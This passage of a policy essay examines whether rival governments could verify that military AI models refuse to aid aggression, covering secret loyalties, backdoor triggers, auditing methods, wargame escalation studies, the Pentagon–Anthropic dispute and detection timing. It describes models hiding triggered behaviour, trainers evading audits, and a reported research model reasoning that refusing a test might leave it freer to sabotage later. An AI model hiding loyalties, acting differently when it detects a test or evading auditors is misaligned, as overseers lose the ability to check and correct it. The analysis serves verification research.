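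Lamerton and Roger's experiment most closely resembles a false anti-aggression commitment. When the user already held extreme views and political violence or sabotage would help a chosen politician, their models encouraged it in about 70 per cent of conversations. They did so in no more than 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician. A state could similarly try to train a model that refuses to plan invasions of every country except a chosen target.

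Treaty auditors would have an advantage here, because China's rivals, for example, would certainly think to ask about Taiwan. Auditors can also ask more than once, which would improve on the 17 per cent success rate. If each answer had an independent 17 per cent chance of revealing the loyalty, ten answers would reveal it 84 per cent of the time. The answers probably aren't independent, though, because a question that fails once is likely to fail again.

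Knowing which country to ask about would not help an inspector if the model complied only after seeing a code word. One of the language models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a vocabulary of 49,152 words and word fragments, so a code made of four of them could be any of about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take roughly 185,000 years.

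### Looking inside the model

Auditors who have a model's weights may not need to guess at hidden trigger phrases. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to search the weights for such a phrase without running the model. The method could often rank part of the phrase as the most suspicious item in the vocabulary. But a trainer who knew about the method could suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour.

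Another method has held up better so far. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary requests. These requests are unlikely to include the hidden trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for requests on which the two models still differ.

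In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Related requests stood out even though nobody had told the auditing system what to look for. The method also detected hidden underperformance and political censorship. When Haselhorst and colleagues acted as a trainer who knew the method, they could not evade detection without weakening the hidden behaviour. However, they tried only one natural kind of evasion, and many of the suspect models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

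This is the best evidence against the sceptical view, but a rival could use the method only if the owner let it measure the model's internal activity. Cankaya's sealed room, where both sides' computers rerun recorded jobs, might make that acceptable to the owner. Even then, the two governments would presumably have to agree on the tests beforehand, so the trainer would know which tests to defeat. An auditor could keep some questions secret, but would struggle to conceal the whole method from a state that had to approve the equipment.

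Checking the training data worked better than questioning in Lamerton and Roger's study. They gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each set of training data, and it picked out examples of the secret loyalty even when these made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though with more false alarms. But a rival state would see only the data the owner chose to show, and an owner who wanted to hide a short retraining job would leave those examples out.

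*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, treats such problems as a reason for more research on defences. That may well be right in the long run. But the paper also notes that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models in ways that questioning does not detect, and a government deciding this year whether to rely on a rival's promise would have to use present methods.

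### One copy on one day

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. One of Anthropic's saboteurs faced an unauthorised demand to release another model. Before refusing, it considered in its written reasoning whether this was a test and noted that refusing might give it more freedom to sabotage later. The auditors could read this reasoning, but a model trained to hide its intentions might not write them down.

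An inspector testing whether a model would refuse an order to attack would find it hard to simulate a war realistically. A real order would arrive with live intelligence and messages from many headquarters, and a simulated one would probably lack some of this detail. A model that could tell the two apart could refuse the order in every inspection and still obey it in a war.

Even honest results cover only the requests the evaluators tried. If a model refuses 10,000 aggressive requests in a row, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. But the order that starts a war might be of another kind, perhaps split into a hundred tasks that each look defensive.

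The result also applies only to the copy that the evaluators tested. Even if fingerprints show that the declared computers still run that copy, the owner can begin retraining another copy as soon as the evaluators finish. Missile inspectors had less reason to worry about this, because a destroyed missile could not be restored.

### Confidence-building measures instead

Lonergan classes the new dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China as confidence-building measures. She does not expect them to slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power, but they might help the two governments communicate and make them less likely to escalate a crisis by accident. She thinks both governments have reasons to want this. They compete fiercely over AI, but both worry about its role in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a 2021 Chinese position paper warned that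 military AI could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

Like the incident channel, measures of this sort are better suited to preventing accidental war than deliberate aggression. A government planning an invasion could even use the channel to deny what it is doing.

Proposals from American and Chinese experts that autumn also focused on accidents and loss of control. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes ideas from unofficial talks meant to inform the two governments. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and health care, and a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically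 to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

Jiang also called for the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* paired American and Chinese perspectives on which uses of AI in national security the two countries might accept.

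These proposals depend on verification to different degrees. Both sides can test a hotline every week by checking that somebody answers. A shared definition needs no inspectors, and it would make later accusations easier to judge. The ban on autonomous attacks is harder to check, because the victim of an attack on its command network might learn who was responsible but not whether a person had approved it.

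Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues more broadly for measures outside formal treaties. It doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. It also thinks the speed of AI development is less of an obstacle than people often suppose, because armies absorb new technology slowly. Commercial developers' testing practices are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes. This would make a promise clearer, even if neither side could check whether the other was keeping it.

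Restraint can be misread even when both sides are watching closely. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation he helped organise in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This supports better communication before a crisis, but it is also a reason to doubt that a restraint hidden inside a model would reassure a rival.

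### Whether an unverifiable promise helps

A state's promise that its AI will refuse to help launch an unprovoked war may still be worth having even if nobody can check it. The promise gives officers, engineers and suppliers a stated rule to follow, and some of them may object if their government tells them to break it. Talks about the rule create contacts that the two sides can use for other purposes. The promise can also lead to worse consequences for a state that later breaches it, since that state would have broken its word as well as started a war.

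That last benefit depends on people finding out that the AI helped plan an invasion, and its role may stay secret for years even though everyone can see the invasion. A further charge of hypocrisy may also do little to deter a government willing to accept the consequences of starting a war. The promise seems more likely to influence a government that is undecided, or one whose officials might leak.

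The opposite risk is false assurance, which critics of detargeting thought had already happened. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) records Congressman Curt Weldon telling the House in June 1997 that Clinton had said on 130 occasions that no Russian missiles were pointed at Americans, or words to that effect. Weldon argued that voters who believed this would see less need to pay for defence. He wanted the president to certify whether the United States could verify the claim. Ron Dellums spoke against the amendment to require this and objected to its wording, but he agreed that they were "trying to verify some things we cannot verify".

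The claim also became broader with repetition. Michael Waller, another critic, counted at least 33 times that Clinton or his vice president had said no nuclear missiles were aimed at the United States. That would have included China's missiles, although China had turned down an American offer of a detargeting agreement.

Weldon and Waller wanted missile defences, so they had a reason to stress the danger of complacency. They showed that politicians had overstated the agreement, but not that the public believed the politicians or that the United States spent less on defence as a result. The American armed forces kept their missiles ready to fire. DeSutter's similar warning about weak treaties is plausible, but this case gives it only limited support.

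There is better evidence that the agreement gave little reassurance when it was most needed. In January 1995, less than eight months after it took effect, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be an American attack. Blair told Congress that the alarm led to an emergency conference with Yeltsin and activated the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. The American promise not to aim missiles at Russia did not prevent this. Russian commanders had little reason to count on the promise because they knew how quickly the United States could re-aim its missiles.

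If neither side could check an anti-aggression commitment, governments would probably keep their defences in case of a crisis. A government that does this loses little if the promise proves false, but it gives up most of the savings the promise was supposed to make possible.

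## What would count as a militarily significant violation

An altered AI model is harder to measure as a violation than extra missiles or diverted nuclear material, because a rival has no comparable quantity to count. Under SALT II, a senator could count the missiles over the limit, and generals could argue about whether a hundred mattered. Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity", a fixed amount of material, for a similar purpose. A second hidden missile costs about as much as the first, but a state that has retrained one copy of a model to accept aggressive orders can put the same file on every computer able to run it. A rival that finds one altered copy therefore can't tell how large the violation is or could become.

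Counting copies would also ignore how much harm each one could do. A thousand altered copies answering cadets' questions at a military academy would threaten nobody, while a single copy with access to a rival's air-defence network might. The two governments would therefore have to base the threshold on what the altered models would let a state's forces do. They would have to decide which orders a model should refuse and then estimate what a state would gain if the model stopped refusing them.

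### Which orders are aggressive

UN General Assembly Resolution 3314, adopted without a vote in December 1974, defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands across a border. Using force first in breach of the Charter counts as initial evidence of aggression, though the Security Council may decide otherwise.

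Developers could use this definition to write training examples for the clearest cases, such as an order to plan the invasion of a peaceful neighbour, which a model should refuse. Self-defence is harder because the Charter permits it "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disagreed about whether a state may strike first when it believes an attack is imminent. The resolution does not settle the matter. After Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, a Soviet attempt to have the UN condemn Israel as the aggressor failed. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Developers would need a rule for how a model should treat both cases, and the two governments would have to agree on it in advance.

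The UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression was written with soldiers, ships and bombs in mind. It lists the blockade of another country's ports, but not the use of malicious software to shut those ports down. The list is open-ended, and one item mentions the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory, so lawyers could argue either way about whether some cyber operations qualify.

For the United States and China, the most serious gap in a commitment against aggression may come from the word "state". Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would not consider an attack on Taiwan to be force against another state. A Chinese model could refuse every task that Beijing considers aggressive and still plan an attack on Taiwan, the war that American officials worry about most. The Security Council could not settle the dispute, because both countries have a veto.

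Recent American operations show how quickly such arguments would arise. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that American forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran in March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a court opinion that mentions media reports about the technology's role in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anyone training an American model to refuse aggression would have to decide whether it should have helped with either operation, and Beijing would probably not accept Washington's answer.

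Even with a perfect definition, the model would depend on the information its users gave it. On August 31, 1939, German agents staged a fake Polish attack on a radio station at Gleiwitz to help justify the invasion that began the next day. A government could similarly deceive a model with false radar tracks and casualty reports. The fingerprint of the model's weights would still match, but the model would be helping to plan an invasion that it had been led to classify as defence.

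Two states could avoid some of these problems by listing forbidden acts instead of defining aggression. Each might promise that its AI would not help attack the other's territory, ships, satellites or military networks unless the other had attacked first. Such a list would rule out AI help with pre-emptive strikes and would not protect third countries, but evaluators could test whether an AI complied with it.

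### Four questions in place of a count

Once the two sides have a list of forbidden tasks, they can judge an altered system by asking four questions:

1. What is the system connected to?
2. How much of the force depends on it?
3. Could people or other software do the same task if it refused?
4. Could the state test the altered system and use it in exercises without anyone outside noticing?

Whether a violation is militarily significant depends partly on whether the altered model can cause harm directly. A model that sends commands to weapons or enters foreign networks can, whereas someone has to act on the text from a model that only displays it before any harm occurs. Significance also depends on scale, since an altered model that guides one drone in a hundred adds little to an attack.

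The third question is what the state could have done anyway. A violator gains only the difference between what its forces can do with the altered system and what they could have done without it. If officers would have produced the same plan a day later, the violation saved the state one day. That could matter a great deal in the middle of a battle but hardly at all six months before one.

The fourth comes from Nitze's argument that hidden missiles are of little use without testing and training, which a rival can see. A rival would see less of AI testing, because much of it takes place on computers, where satellites can't photograph it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test a new version of Claude before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real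 tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers.

Whether a violation is militarily significant also depends on the rival's own forces. An altered model that could disable a few radar stations might be decisive against a country with a handful of exposed missiles, but nearly useless against one whose submarines could still retaliate. If a system is easy to test in secret, a rival should expect no warning beyond what it gets from inspecting computers, though ease of secret testing alone doesn't make the system significant.

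### Five cases

The table applies the four questions to five kinds of system. The verdicts are judgements based on reasoning, because nobody has published tests or intelligence that would settle them. "One copy" means one altered model at one site, though that model may be able to run many tasks at once.

| System | Connected to | Dependence of the force | If it refused | Secret testing | When a violation would matter |
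|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory model | Researchers' computers | None | No military task would stop | Easy | Not while it stays in the laboratory |
| Staff planning assistant | Intelligence files and planning software | Grows with the number of headquarters using it | Officers could do the work more slowly | Easy | Only at scale |
| Group of cyber agents | Foreign networks | Low, but a few agents may be enough | Human hackers could do part of it | Easy on copies of networks, harder on real ones | At one copy, if the targets are vital |
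| Drone force | Weapons | High in some armies | Pilots or simpler guidance could do part of it | Flights are visible, the change is not | Only at scale |
| System advising on nuclear use | A leader's briefings | One decision affects every nuclear weapon | Human advisers could do it | Easy | At one copy, with the least certainty |

**The laboratory model** is the easiest case to dismiss. Researchers routinely remove a model's refusals to study how it behaves, and a treaty that treated each experiment as a violation would produce constant accusations. The altered model could still end up in a command post, so a rival that learned of it would have reason to examine the state's military computers more closely, but the rival would not yet have lost anything.

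A staff planning assistant reads intelligence, drafts orders and compares courses of action. The Pentagon used Claude in roughly this way. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes the model in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and was not connected to "effectors", the systems that can launch a weapon.

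An altered assistant would become militarily significant when it was running across most of the aggressor's headquarters and the officers there could not keep up without it. A single altered assistant would save labour in planning the opening moves but would not change the result, because the aggressor chooses when to attack and can give human planners months to prepare. Speed matters more after the first day, when the enemy has reacted and dozens of headquarters have to rewrite their orders at the same time.

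**Cyber agents** are AI systems that search networks for weaknesses and break in. Even a small violation involving them could be militarily significant, because a single site can run many agents without trucks, crews or runways. One altered model may be enough if its agents can shut down the radars or communications that the rival needs in order to respond, whereas even a thousand agents that can only deface websites would not matter. The violating state could rehearse an attack on a private copy of the rival's network, but it would probably have to explore the real network to build an accurate copy, and the rival might notice.

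A single drone that attacks when it should have refused could kill people and start a crisis, but it would not give its owner a usable military advantage. Thousands of them might, especially if they could keep flying after jamming had cut off their pilots. The refusal would probably have to come from the software that assigns missions, because a small drone's computer mostly matches camera images to types of target and has no information about which side started the war. Altering the mission software could change the whole force at once, so an inspector would have more reason to worry about one altered mission server than about one altered drone.

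The drones' flights would be visible, but they could look the same whichever model controlled the drones. As with the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, a legal exercise could conceal a forbidden one.

**A system that advises on nuclear use** is the hardest to judge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons, but that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people deciding. A leader determined to strike would not need a machine's approval, and so would gain little from removing the system's refusals. But a system that presented a strike as reasonable might influence an undecided leader with ten minutes to interpret a radar warning.

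Counting a single altered copy as significant stretches the definition here, because bad advice about nuclear weapons could ruin the violator as well as its rival. But the rival would have no chance to recover, and there might be only one such system to alter. Two governments could reasonably decide to keep models out of this role, so that they would not have to argue about what the models would refuse.

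### How much a restraint changes behaviour

These judgements assume that a model behaves very differently with a restraint than without one. Wargame experiments offer some evidence about this, but none of those described here compares a model trained to refuse aggression with a retrained copy.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested a very light restraint on one small model, Mistral 7B, which played eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The restraint was an instruction of fewer than 50 words that told the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. Over ten runs with the instruction added, the average score fell 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and violent escalation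 fell by more than 80 per cent.

An instruction that merely summarised research on escalation reduced the average by 8 per cent. Making the model's choices less random, with no new instruction, reduced it by 48 per cent. So a short instruction can greatly change how this model plays, and an owner could undo the change by deleting a sentence. Elbaum and Panter picked a model with little safety training because they wanted a hard test, but that also makes it a poor stand-in for the much larger models an army would use in 2026. Nuclear actions disappeared under the de-escalation instruction, but there had been only about six across all ten baseline runs.

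A larger model may lose its restraint even if nobody alters the model. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. They chose from 30 options, scored up to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median peak score of 175, roughly nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, beyond the level for threatening strategic strikes. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one.

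Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between those scenarios may explain part of the change. But the same weights produced both patterns. A state could keep its promise never to retrain a model, and the model's restraint could still fail as time ran out, when a rival would most want to rely on it.

Payne's games also provide rough evidence on whether losing restraint brings an advantage. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. That fits the idea that a willingness to escalate helps a player win, but 12 games are very few, and a simulated leader who wins with nuclear weapons doesn't suffer the consequences. Elbaum and Panter's wargame provides no evidence on this question because it did not measure whether countries achieved their aims.

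Claude Sonnet 4 never started a full strategic nuclear war under either condition, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games. An aggressor that observed only that limit could still do nearly everything it wanted.

Jensen and colleagues put nuclear-policy questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. On escalation questions, the share of answers in favour of threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across the models. Almost all of these answers were for threats. When the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike, the share rose significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and did not change significantly for the other five.

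The models were also inconsistent. Each answered every question five times, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average share of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. A restraint would have to change behaviour by more than this ordinary variation before a rival could safely give up anything in return.

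Outright refusal is rarer still. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested about twenty models on military questions and found that the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. An army that removed these refusals would see almost no difference on average. But the refusals tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when the rules of engagement authorise force or how soldiers should treat detainees. The average refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to significance, because a model might refuse only nine of more than 500 questions, and those might be the important ones.

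### If the state could simply use something else

Even a restraint that worked every time might not affect a war. States have long started wars without AI. If a model refuses to plan an invasion, the government can buy a different model or order its officers to plan it. On this view, a state that secretly removes the refusal saves some trouble but gains no military advantage, so the violation is not militarily significant, however many copies of the model it alters.

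This objection is partly wrong on the law. An anti-aggression commitment covers all of a state's AI systems, so an army would break it by replacing a restrained model with an unrestrained one, just as it would by retraining the restrained model. The army could lawfully substitute only people and ordinary software. But a government willing to start an illegal war may not care which method breaks the commitment, so it still matters how easily an army can replace a model it already uses.

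The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 provides some evidence. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on February 24, 2026 that he "had many other vendors to choose from". Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk.

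The Pentagon had a substitute within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal for classified military systems, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), an NPR report. Switching to it took longer. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, Bloomberg Government reported. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. He added that the work on Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, had moved "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report, said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.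 The whole process had taken a little over seven months.

This partly supports the objection. An army at war replaced the model its analysts relied on, and there is no public report that an operation failed as a result. Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT, but he had led the Pentagon's side of the negotiations and was unlikely to say otherwise.

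The case is weaker evidence about trained refusals. Anthropic's two restrictions were terms in a contract, and the court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. The dispute did not depend on Claude refusing anything. The closest the court record comes to a trained refusal is from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to enable the uses the agency needed, so a refusal is not much of an obstacle when the owner and the developer agree.

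A government that can compel its developers can have a restraint removed without their agreement and without finding another supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Pentagon also had substitutes because no treaty bound the other developers. Michael said that relying on any single company's model had been a mistake and that the Pentagon now wanted several. Having several models gives an army alternatives when one company imposes its own limits, but if every company had to train in the same refusal, all the models would refuse the same orders. OpenAI had sought limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to Anthropic's, and later had to amend its agreement.

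The seven months also show how a state could gain time by secretly retraining a restrained model it already relies on instead of replacing it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. The slow part was everything around it, including security approvals, connections to other software and the habits of people who had learned which of Claude's answers to check. A retrained copy of the same model would keep most of those connections and habits, which could save the state months.

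### Growing dependence on AI

The American government made two arguments about Anthropic that seem to conflict. Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers, which suggests that no single model mattered much. But he also argued that restrictions on a model could endanger military operations. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. A federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation a month earlier, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

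Both arguments can be right over different periods. An army can replace a model in several months, but not in the hour after the model refuses. Until the army has a substitute, the model's refusal constrains it, so secretly removing that refusal has some military value.

The military value of a violation depends on how well people could do the model's work themselves. One American official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, a twelvefold difference. That is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares two sets of tools more than it compares working with and without AI. If the same ratio applied to military planning, a headquarters that could revise its orders in two hours with AI would need a full day without it. If the army had meanwhile cut its planning staff by half, it might need two days. The same altered model would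 then be worth about twice as much to the smaller staff.

The change will probably be gradual. Kahn calls software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and says that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. In September 2026, according to the official quoted by Vincent, users of the Pentagon's main unclassified portal still could not build AI agents or connect the models to their inboxes. For such staff work the replacement objection is still strong. It is weaker for drones that have to choose targets after losing contact with their pilots, and for cyber operations that move faster than human hackers can, because the army has no people who could do those jobs in time.

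A threshold that two governments agreed on could be wrong a few years later, even if neither had broken its promise. An army could measure its dependence on AI by running an exercise with the AI switched off and seeing how much slower its headquarters became. Its rival would need to know the result to set the threshold, but the result would also show the rival which systems to attack.

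## Whether detection can come in time when retraining takes days

Two governments that agreed on which violations mattered would still have to discover them early enough to act. Effective verification therefore depends on three lengths of time:

detection time + response time ≤ time to advantage.

Time to advantage runs from the start of a violation until the violator can get a usable military benefit from it. Detection time runs from the same point until the other side is confident enough to act. Response time is how long that side then takes to cancel the benefit.

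Violations are easier to detect in time when weapons programmes are slow. The Krasnoyarsk radar, for example, probably still needed at least three years of work when American satellites found it. Retraining an AI model to accept aggressive orders may take only days, but the state must then test the model, install it on the computers its forces use, and use it for long enough to gain an advantage. Its rival has the total time of these four steps to detect the violation, and retraining may be the shortest of them.

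### How long retraining takes

By calculation, the retraining job described earlier would take ten to eleven hours on 16 chips. Developers have also published times for real projects, all with harmless aims.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trained safer behaviour into small open models of three sizes. The complete process took three to five days for each size on one workstation with four graphics chips. *Glasseek* (2026) retrained a 9-billion-parameter model to carry out searches. That took about 15 hours on 16 chips, then about 48 hours on 32 chips, a little under three days in all.

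*Olmo 3* (2025) reports how long each stage took in training Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from scratch. Basic training lasted about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips. All the later training took about nine days, even though the developers ran each stage several times to find the best settings and lost at least a day to unstable equipment.

Training after the main phase can also take a lot of compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 17,000 chip-hours for a round in which the model learned from worked examples, compared with roughly 25,000 for the main phase. The final round used 763, about 3 per cent of the main phase's total. These figures leave out tests, retries and runs that the developers discarded.

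A violator would want the model to stop refusing to help with aggression, which should take less work than teaching it new skills. But a military model would probably be very large, and careful engineers would make several attempts, both of which would add time. A few days is a reasonable estimate for the whole job, though no army has published a record of doing it.

### How fast armies field new models

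On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy set a target of deploying the latest commercial models "within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for buying them (Department of War, 2026). Microsoft had needed 18 months to put OpenAI's GPT-4 on its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

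To speed up fielding, Hegseth's memo lists testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also tells programme managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace at commercial speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (roughly, the risk that a model will not behave as its users intend). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

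The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, but that meant changing suppliers. A retrained copy of a model already in service might need no new approval, particularly if the state was hiding the change from most of its own officials.

The 30-day target matters even if the Pentagon often misses it. An army that builds a fast route for lawful updates can also use it for an unlawful one. Frequent updates would also make verification harder for a rival, because each new model has a new fingerprint and needs new tests. If an army used models from three suppliers and each released a new version every two months, evaluators would have to test 18 models a year. Unless they finished each test within the 30 days, the army would have to wait for them.

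The strategy also conflicts with an anti-aggression commitment because it requires models free of usage policies that might limit "lawful military applications". A lawyer could argue that a war of aggression is unlawful, so refusing to plan one is acceptable. But a department that sees a supplier's limits as obstacles would probably not welcome limits set by a rival.

### The chance of detection within ten days

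Suppose that a state needs three days to retrain a model, five to test it and two to install it, and can benefit from it immediately. Its time to advantage is ten days. Suppose also that the rival has the same chance of discovering the violation on every day that it continues, and that discovery takes 60 days on average. The chance of discovery within ten days is then

1 − exp(−10/60) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 per cent. Even after six weeks, the rival would have only an even chance of knowing.

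To have a 90 per cent chance of discovering the violation within ten days, the rival would have to cut its average detection time to about 4.3 days. By comparison, it would have a 99.3 per cent chance of discovering a ten-year weapons programme before it is finished, even if detection takes two years on average. The chance is higher despite monitoring that is 12 times slower, because the weapons programme lasts five times as long as its average detection time, while the retraining job lasts only a sixth as long as its own. Milburn and Watman's optimistic estimate for SALT II similarly relied on a long programme with several chances to catch it.

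These figures assume that the rival can respond instantly. If it needs five days, it must discover the violation in the first five, and its chance of acting in time falls to 8 per cent. If it needs ten days or more, it has no chance, however good its monitoring is.

| Time to advantage | Average detection time | Response time | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 60 days | None | 15% |
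| 10 days | 60 days | 5 days | 8% |
| 10 days | 4.3 days | None | 90% |
| 10 days | 4.3 days | 5 days | 68% |
| 40 days | 60 days | 5 days | 44% |
| 7 months | 60 days | 5 days | 97% |
| 10 years | 2 years | None | 99% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 3 years | 97% |

The 60-day average is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how quickly a state would discover a rival's retraining. The real average may be longer, given that American intelligence took about three years to detect a problem with Russia's 9M729 missile. The constant detection rate is also a simplification, because an army would be easier to catch while it was installing a model in many places than while a few engineers were retraining it.

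Governments have seldom responded to violations within days, and the United States often took years to respond to Soviet and Russian ones. Research on AI agreements often does not address this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to find and control AI chips, does not specify what response should follow detection. Scher and Thiergart also exclude enforcement from the scope of their report.

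### What faster detection would take

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considered the timing problem for large training runs in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He wrote that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". He proposed that the computers report on a run while it is in progress and that each side have a way to challenge the other quickly. The two governments would also agree on penalties in advance, beginning with extra inspections or a loss of market access.

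Agreeing on a response in advance could make it faster, as it did when Congress authorised battleships before another country had broken the naval treaty. Treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation would save more time. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent for presuming the worst of a state that obstructs verification. If an army had to let its rival check a suspect computer within 24 hours, and refusing counted as a violation, the rival would not need to spend months establishing what the army was hiding.

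Random checks of hashed records could be fast enough in principle. An average detection time of 4.3 days requires about a 21 per cent chance of discovery each day. To achieve that, the rival would need about 230 checks a day if one job in a thousand used the altered model, and about 23,000 if only one in 100,000 did. Computers could perform that many if engineers managed to build and secure a system like Cankaya's.

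But these checks catch an altered model only when an army runs it on a declared computer. A state could retrain and test the model on hidden chips, then install it on the morning of the attack. The rival's daily checks would find nothing for the first nine or ten days, then find a mismatch on the last day, when it would be too late.

To get an earlier warning, the rival would have to find the hidden chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how many inspections a government would need to find a secret training run in the United States. Its example is a run of 10²⁶ operations spread over about 130 sites with 16 chips each, hidden among roughly 235,000 businesses that use enough electricity to disguise them. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

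Parshall allowed two years because he assumed a treaty would slow AI progress. At that slower pace, a developer who would otherwise train for longer than two years would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. At the recent pace, the same reasoning gives a limit of only about four and a half months.

A retraining job needs only one of these 16-chip sites. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single site among 235,000, inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of them. Doing that in ten days would take more than 22,000 visits a day, whereas America's workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall also assumed inspectors could trust the electricity meters, which would be a poor assumption if the violator was the government that ran them.

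Faster detection would also reveal more secrets. Daley points out that a series of computing records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that gaps in the records could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival might learn from the daily records of military computers when an army was preparing an operation. A government might accept a yearly inspection but refuse to share such information constantly.

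### How nuclear inspectors cope with short times

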